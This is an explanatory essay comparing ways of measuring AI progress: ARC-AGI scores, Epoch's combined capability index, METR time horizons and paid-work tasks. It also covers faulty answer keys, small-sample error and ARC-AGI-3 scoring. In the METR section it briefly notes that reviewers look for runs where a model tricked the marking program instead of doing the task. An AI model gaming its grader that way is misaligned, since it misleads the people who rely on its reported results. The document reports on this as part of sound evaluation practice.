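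Krakauer analysed models from different periods separately, using four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. He interprets the drop as a sign that the newer models had begun to specialise, but acknowledges that he can't confirm the change statistically with only four models from the later period. The best models were getting close to full marks on some of these tests, which leaves little variation for a common factor to explain.

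Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share for the first component of human test scores. The higher figures for AI are not directly comparable because models, unlike the people in a good study, are not a random sample from a population. Companies build each model to improve on the last, and most models have learned from much of the same text.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two ways a common factor could arise. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which must be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies work on all of them.

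The history of AI includes examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in fairly unselected text from the web, and then did better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Benchmark scores could look much the same in either case, so we can't use a large first principal component to determine whether the ability behind them is narrow or general.

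Epoch's second component was only borderline significant. It had high positive weights on tests where models act as agents, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of video understanding, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The analyst couldn't find a good name for this combination until a colleague suggested "Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

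Anthropic had concentrated on programming by agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. This looks more like the contingent world. Epoch calls the evidence weak and regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as a stronger sign. But that spending could have another explanation, since training on many specialised tasks could also improve a model at tasks outside the training data.

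Zhu instead tested predictions. He hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either each model's average score on those eleven or three factors extracted from the scores. Four of his benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated professional work or multi-step jobs with tools. The average predicted 77% of the variation in scores on these four, and the three factors predicted 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

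These results came from linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. When Zhu used methods built from decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups by whether they pass some cut-off, the single average predicted better than the three factors. The tree methods were less accurate overall, perhaps because 96 rows were too few to learn from, so the linear results deserve more weight. They suggest that a single average leaves out a little useful information. For a rough ranking, the 77% is probably the more important number.

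The difference between the two worlds matters more to someone who relies on one benchmark than to someone who averages many. In a deep world, a company can't raise its puzzle scores without improving its models in general, so the leaderboard stays informative even if every company competes to top it. In a contingent world, a company could improve its models on the puzzles alone. Past correlations between puzzle scores and other abilities would then be a poor guide, because they date from when companies were improving all these abilities together.

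Epoch suggests checking this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and isn't in the models' training data, to see whether its scores follow the common factor. ARC-AGI-3 was fairly close to this when it came out. The best models failed it almost completely while doing very well on many other tests, which fits the contingent picture. The leading models' scores have since risen to nearly 100%, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the rise came from general improvement or from work on this kind of task. Epoch acknowledges that the check is hard to do because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Tests that top models fail also attract more attention, so the well-known examples aren't a fair sample.

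### Why ARC-AGI got an axis of its own

All of these studies compare models only with one another. This is a serious omission for ARC-AGI, because Bouchard's case for the test rested on comparing models with people. In September 2026, researchers published an extension of Epoch's index that included people as test-takers, and it placed ARC-AGI very differently.

Human scores show the difficulty with a single index most clearly. Average people get about 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 100% on VPCT, a test of visual puzzles. Highly educated people get about 22% on a difficult multiple-choice test of sciences outside their own field, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, doing well in science and poorly on the puzzles.

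An index that gives each test-taker one number can't represent this. If people beat a model on the puzzles, they must get the higher number, which predicts that they will also beat the model in science. In the one-dimensional version of their index, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT. This matters to anyone who reads that version as a measure of all-round ability, because models have compared worst with people on the omitted tests.

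The extended index gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which express how much it depends on each ability, as well as a difficulty *b* and a score *g* that guessing alone would earn. The expected score is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − *b*),

where *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker can make up for a weakness in one ability with strength in another, but only if the benchmark gives weight to both. A test with nearly all its weight on θ₁ reveals almost nothing about the other three.

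The researchers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most purely. ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-1 and VPCT defined the ability the researchers called fluid intelligence. The other three were scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and one defined largely by older question-answering tests. The version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than the version with one.

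The best models were above every human group, including experts, on the science axis. They had probably passed average people on the fluid intelligence axis but were still behind experts.

The separate axis fits Bouchard's argument that ARC-AGI captures something most benchmarks miss. But if that argument is right, ARC-AGI scores can't also stand in for what other benchmarks measure. A model's puzzle score would be a weak guide to its scientific knowledge or its ability to carry out long computer tasks.

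The name "fluid intelligence" also calls for some caution, because it is the researchers' label for whatever makes test-takers do well on these puzzles, which could include visual perception. Two of the three tests that define the axis come from the same designers.

The axes are also less certain than they look. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. To get a stable result, they had to assume that experts were at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that each new model in a family tended to improve on the one before. Both assumptions are reasonable, though the first is doubtful for puzzles, where professional expertise may not help.

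Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models had not yet reached the average person on the fluid intelligence axis. The opposite patterns are visible in the raw scores, so the existence of a separate axis is much better supported than any claim about where people and models stand on it.

### Leading models in a different order

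People who follow leaderboards often care most about the few models at the top. These were released within months of one another, so the release-date effect can do little to make their rankings agree. The table below gives scores that OpenAI published at Astra's launch. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and the last column is a combined index from Artificial Analysis.

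| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Artificial Analysis index (v4.1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | 63.6% | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – | 63.8% | 62.1 |

Astra led ARC-AGI-3 by a wide margin, but it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam against Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%, according to OpenAI's own figures. The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 before Fable 5.1 came out.

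Claude Opus 5 allows a more direct comparison because it was evaluated on both tests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 30.16%, less than half of Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness. But Opus 5 scored more than six points higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam. The table doesn't show whether the two companies' models had the same tools for the exam, so the exact gap is uncertain.

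The tests require very different abilities. ARC Prize describes the games in ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and they require no academic knowledge. A model can be excellent at figuring out such games and still be second best at answering specialist questions.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores, from the leaderboard that Bouchard recommended in 2025, also rank the five models differently from the combined index, with a rank correlation of −0.6. Five models are too few to establish a negative relation, and their ARC-AGI-2 scores range only from 89.2% to 95.0%, a difference of about seven of the 120 tasks. Still, a buyer who picked the top model on ARC-AGI-2 would have chosen the one that came fourth of the five on the combined index.

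Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 was also brief. By mid-November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The test that had most sharply separated the leading companies' models in September now barely distinguished them.

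## Choosing between one benchmark, a combined index and a time horizon

Bouchard's first claim was that ARC-AGI-2 would measure progress toward AGI better than any other benchmark or metric. Bouchard called nearly all the alternatives "almost entirely unhelpful" for this purpose, but the post doesn't mention the time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people. The nonprofit METR had introduced that measure in March 2025. The other main rival, the Epoch Capabilities Index, came out later that year.

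### How the index joins many tests together

A benchmark can separate two models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, so their scores wouldn't show which was better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this problem by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its index, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

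score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, measures how sharply scores rise as models improve, and it is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are similarly hard. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a model's capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty. The model scores σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1), or about 73%. A model one unit above scores 88%, one 1.5 units above scores 95%, and one two units above scores 98%. The first half unit raises the score by 23 points, from 50%, and the last raises it by only 3, which is why it is hard to distinguish the best models by their scores on a nearly saturated test.

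With the formula, we can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and the first has a difficulty of 0. Model X takes only the first and scores 73%, so its capability is 0.5. Model Y takes both. It scores 88% on the first, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the second, which means its capability is half a unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 1.5. Model Z takes only the second and scores 50%, so its capability is 1.5. Z is therefore one unit ahead of X, a comparison we can make only because Y took both tests.

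With real data, the slopes and difficulties are unknown too, so a computer searches for the values of α, *C* and *D* that together best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with fewer than four scores. They also left release dates out of the calculation, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

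Epoch AI now bases its index on 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. The benchmarks include ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, METR's time horizons and two measures of paid work. Anyone who follows the index is therefore already following Bouchard's leaderboard as one of many inputs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure based on how long tasks take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools that the models get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

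Each model then attempts the same tasks, with six runs per task, and a program marks the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which a model tricked the marking program instead of doing the task. The suite had 228 tasks when Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of them, METR had too few successful human attempts, or none it could rely on, so it used an expert's estimate of the human completion time.

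METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in minutes, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

The left-hand side is called the logit of *p*, and it is zero when *p* is 50%. The numbers *a* and *b* describe the model, and *b* is larger if the model's success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. For an invented model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero when log₂ *t* = 6, so the model's 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. The curve gives it a 73% chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 27% chance on a 256-minute task.

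Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only about 9 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The shorter figure matters more to anyone who plans to give a model work without checking the results.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. Many people misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for two hours, but models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success at every task of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third.

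### Testing the index against single benchmarks

Ho and colleagues compared the index with single benchmarks by checking how well each predicted METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability, *C*, and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons, then tested the line on the other 40%. They repeated this with the logit of the score on one benchmark in place of *C*.

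They report the results as R², the share of the variation in the horizons that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. Predicting the average horizon for every model gives 0, and a method that does worse than that has a negative R².

The value was 0.85 for the combined scale and 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test, and the median for the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and LiveBench both had negative values. FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, had a higher value than the combined scale, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

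These results favour the index over a benchmark picked at random. They don't show that it beats the best single benchmark, because six benchmarks had a higher R². But each of those six covered at most 13 models, about half as many as the index, and a high R² is much more likely to occur by chance with so few. Even the 0.85 probably depends on only about ten models in the test group. The models were also released over several years, so any two measures that rise with time will agree to some extent, just as release dates inflate the correlations between benchmarks.

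The fitted line converts capability (C*) into a time horizon in minutes, with the formula horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives a predicted horizon of just under 4 minutes, close to METR's estimate. GPT-5's 2.65 gives about three hours, somewhat more than METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. A difference of 0.2 in capability doubles the predicted horizon, and the ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

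A more basic limit of the comparison is that METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a benchmark that predicts METR's horizons well is a good predictor of success at that sort of work. A puzzle test could do badly because it measures something that matters to general intelligence but that programming doesn't require. Bouchard could therefore accept every number in the comparison and still prefer ARC-AGI-2. Also, none of the individual figures above is for ARC-AGI.

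### Weaknesses of the index

An index value is hard to interpret on its own. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the scores the formula predicts, so someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and acknowledges that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. If a new model reaches 160, a reader can tell that it improved on GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not what it can do.

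Epoch recalculates all values whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's published value may move slightly without the model being retested. The values also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions and answers would not change. They think their own selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

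A single number also hides differences such as the one Epoch found between Claude and OpenAI models. Ho and colleagues found that on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than their capability predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this. The size of each step depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 equals one from 130 to 145 only because psychologists built the scale that way. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much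 the same. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

### Weaknesses of the time horizon

A time horizon in hours and minutes is much easier to understand than index points, but METR has trouble finding tasks that are long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which its predicted success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

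New tasks help, but they also change the results for old models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR revised its evaluations again in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

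The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much errors in them could matter. If METR's workers were unusually fast or slow by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change their growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, which would change the growth rate.

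Nguyen and Fithian asked whether equal increases in the horizon represent equal improvements. In METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible one, fitted to the results of 26 AI models. The flexible version was better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. In it, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

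This criticism mainly affects models from around GPT-4's time, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the chart, and they find that human time is a good guide to difficulty across the whole suite. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks was closely related to a difficulty estimate based only on models' successes and failures (R² = 0.81). But the relationship could flatten or steepen again among longer tasks, and the straight-line method wouldn't show it.

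Lewis objects more broadly to treating hours as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability. I find this plausible. If it is right, the horizon can show that AI is improving, but not that its ability is growing exponentially.

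The index and the horizon both suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but their agreement may not be a good reason to trust them more. Lewis argues that they may share a flaw, since both join older, simpler tests to newer ones that separate recent models more sharply, and they do so at about the same point. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Epoch has also since added METR's horizons to the index, so a new comparison between the two would be partly circular.

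### Measures built on paid work

Neither measure directly shows employers whether AI can do the work that people get paid for. GDPval comes closer. According to Liu and colleagues, its tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed them to resemble their real work. A program can check whether computer code runs, but a person or an AI model has to judge a business report. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, an AI model, which makes the marking cheap but means that the scores depend on that model's judgment.

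Data from inside companies suggest that success on tidy tasks exaggerates what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. The tasks that models could reliably complete at these companies were far shorter than the forecasts implied. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Because the forecasts extrapolate from METR's measurements, the gap may partly be due to errors in the extrapolation rather than in the measurements. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

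METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This suggests that a model can be very good at programming but poor at judging which programs are worth writing.

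Lewis tentatively suggests that money may be the least bad measure of AI capability, since people already use it to compare very different kinds of work. But if Chollet's definition of intelligence is right, money wouldn't suit Bouchard's purpose, because that definition doesn't count skill at particular jobs.

### The case for watching one benchmark

A score on one benchmark is easy to interpret. A score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 means that the model solved 54% of the puzzles, and anyone can look at the published examples to see what they involve. No later recalculation will change that score. By contrast, an index value depends on the results of many other models on dozens of tests, and a time horizon depends on how fast a group of contractors worked.

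With a single benchmark, one organisation can also test every model by the same procedure. The index has to use results from elsewhere, and Ho and colleagues note that outside sources often ran different models with different harnesses. ARC-AGI can have this problem too, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but the foundation publishes both scores and labels the harness. Readers would find it hard to notice such a difference in an average of 59 benchmarks.

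METR also takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model, and it doesn't evaluate every important one. In the summer of 2026 it still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon. A puzzle test with automatic marking is easier to keep up to date.

I think the best argument for a single benchmark is that it can reveal a weakness that an average hides. In Ho and colleagues' list of notable models, o3 at its high setting is level with Grok 4 and behind only GPT-5. At its medium setting, o3 solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2. Someone who looked only at the combined scale would have had no reason to suspect that one of the top models failed almost completely at puzzles that ordinary people could do.

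ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark that pinpointed the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond memorisation. The combined scale is less precise about dates. Ho and colleagues' method placed the acceleration in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. When they ran it on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

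A single benchmark can reveal a sudden change only in the abilities it tests. ARC-AGI-1 was well suited to detecting models that could reason about unfamiliar puzzles, but it would not have detected a sudden improvement in persuasion or laboratory work. Nobody could have known in 2019 which ability would change next, so people who praise the benchmark that detected the last big change are choosing it with hindsight.

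### Judging Bouchard's claim

Bouchard's first claim was already wrong about tracking growth when the post appeared. o3 and o4-mini still scored too close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 to compare, but METR had already published time horizons for both. By September 2026, five leading models scored between 89% and 95% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly too close to the maximum to compare. The benchmark was a good gauge of progress for roughly a year, but forecasters need one that lasts much longer.

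A combined index is better suited to tracking progress over time, because new tests can replace saturated ones without breaking the series. METR used one to investigate whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Still, a single benchmark that saturates after a year could not have supported the estimate.

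The claim is easier to defend if progress toward AGI means progress in learning unfamiliar things efficiently. The ARC-AGI series tries to isolate that ability, unlike the index and the horizon. However, none of the three measures the distance to human-level intelligence.

The choice of measure therefore depends on which of the four uses the reader has in mind.

| Use of the score | One benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-2 | Combined index | Time horizon | Paid-work tasks |
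|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking today's models | Reliable only for similar tasks, and only while scores are well spread | Good for a rough overall order, but hides specialities | Useful for software work, with wide margins of error | Best for a buyer whose work resembles the tasks |
| Tracking growth over years | Poor, because scores soon reach the top | Best of the four, if benchmarks stay varied | Good for software, as long as the suite has enough long tasks | Useful if the marking stays consistent |
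| Measuring distance to human-level intelligence | Poor, because one gap is not the whole distance | Poor, because the standard index includes no people | Poor, because long software tasks are only part of what people can do | Partial, and only if AGI means doing paid work |
| Setting a hurdle that any AGI must clear | Best of the four, if AGI really requires the skill | Unsuitable, because strengths can offset a failure | Weak, because no particular length marks human level | Suitable if AGI means doing most paid work |

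## Checking the questions, the marking and the human comparison

A faulty test produces misleading scores whether readers follow it alone or in an average of 59 benchmarks. Before relying on a score, readers can check whether the answer key is right, how many tasks the test has, how the scoring rule converts answers into a percentage, and which people the human figures describe.

### Wrong answer keys

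FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, shows how much even careful benchmark makers can underestimate their errors. Expert mathematicians write its problems and other mathematicians review them. Epoch AI, which runs the test, at first found errors in about 1 in 20 of the problems it reviewed a second time. It later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and cautiously estimated the error rate at 10%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI then corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original test, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

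Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. It reports that scores are higher across the board on the corrected version, but that models rank much as before. The errors therefore mattered little to people who used the old version only to rank models, but they badly misled anyone who wanted to know how much of this mathematics was still beyond AI, because the old scores counted mistakes in the problems as failures by the models.

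A single error can still affect one company's scores more than others'. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI discovered in January 2026 that its marking program had mishandled one of the hardest problems. When it re-marked the old answers, it found that five model configurations, all OpenAI's, had solved the problem. Epoch also found a mistake in the wording of a public problem, which several models had answered correctly as it was worded.

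In programming tests, the answer key is usually a set of automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a real bug report from an open-source software project. The model writes a fix without seeing the checks, and it passes only if the repaired program passes all of them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

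The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a check that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the checks required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so working fixes that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% of the problems had checks for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the checks also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

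The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

A score above 84% is possible, because OpenAI called the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might still solve some of them. It might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or repair the two extra faults without being asked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had seen some of them in training. A score above 84% would therefore raise the question of how the model had met the checks' requirements. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement.

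OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another programming test, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test in much the same way.

The answers in Humanity's Last Exam are also in dispute. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 2,500 questions written by subject experts and meant to be the last academic exam of its kind that AI would need. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article adds that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the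 exam's makers, did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

The latest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. The team approved 668 questions (27%) without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. More than 27% of the original answers may have been right, because an unsettled question may be sound and the team's list of faults includes bad notation as well as wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

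Some of that gain may be artificial. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used answers from several AI models to help find and repair faults, which could have biased the revised answer key toward answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and FutureHouse and Scale AI also found many errors. A correction of 7 to 10 points is about as large as the nearly 8-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the original exam. Fable would still lead if the faults lowered both models' scores equally, but nobody can tell from the two totals whether they did.

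Faulty questions make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have the wrong answer in the key, and a model is marked wrong on all of them. If the model scores 50%, those questions account for a tenth of its failures, but if it scores 90%, they account for half. So when the best scores stall a little short of 100%, it is worth finding out whether anyone has checked the remaining failures by hand.

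### Too few tasks

The corrected version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest part, has 43 problems, so each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points. Even if every problem is sound, the score depends partly on which problems the mathematicians happened to write. A model that could solve half of all problems of this kind might easily solve 18 or 25 of these 43.

The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* tasks, then

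standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 50% on 43 problems, the standard error is √(0.25/43) = 0.076, or 7.6 points. A model's success rate on problems of this kind will usually be within two standard errors of its score, so a model that scores 50% could have a success rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Epoch's published scores leave out two problems that it has made public. With the remaining 41, each problem is worth 2.4 points and the standard error at 50% is 7.8 points.

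A test needs four times as many tasks to halve the standard error of its score. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.6 points for the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and 1 point for the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam therefore gives a more precise score, but errors from wrong answers in the key don't cancel out as more faulty questions are added.

Reported records often rest on much smaller differences than this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Even a gap of 30 percentage points can be due to chance when the groups are small. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of one group of 28 Tier 4 problems and 55% of another group of 20. Epoch did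 not consider this difference significant either. If the two groups were equally hard for the model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, according to an exact calculation.

Two models that take the same test get the same mix of easy and hard problems, so a comparison between them is often more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. The most informative evidence is a list of the problems that only one of the two models solved. If that list has a single entry, it provides almost no evidence about which model is better.

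Technical failures can affect a score as much as sampling error. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, it couldn't get an answer to three of them because of connection errors, even after at least ten retries, and marked them wrong. The model's official score was 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. If it had solved those three, it would have scored 25%.

### What a percentage means on ARC-AGI-3

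Unlike most benchmark scores, an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how efficiently the model played as well as the share of tasks it solved.

The test has 135 small computer games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 reserved for the ARC Prize competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. *ARC-AGI-3* sets a minimum of six levels per game. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

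For every level a model completes, the scoring rule compares its number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. In *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for such games that used the official scoring program, the formula is

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100% on that level. A model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it goes on. A model that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score at most 115% on a level.

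The example with 100 actions could not occur in an official run. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. That model would have been stopped after 50 actions and scored zero, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, so finishing only the first level at human pace earns 1/21 of the marks, or about 5%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model can't make up for an unfinished level by playing the others very well. The final result is the average over all games.

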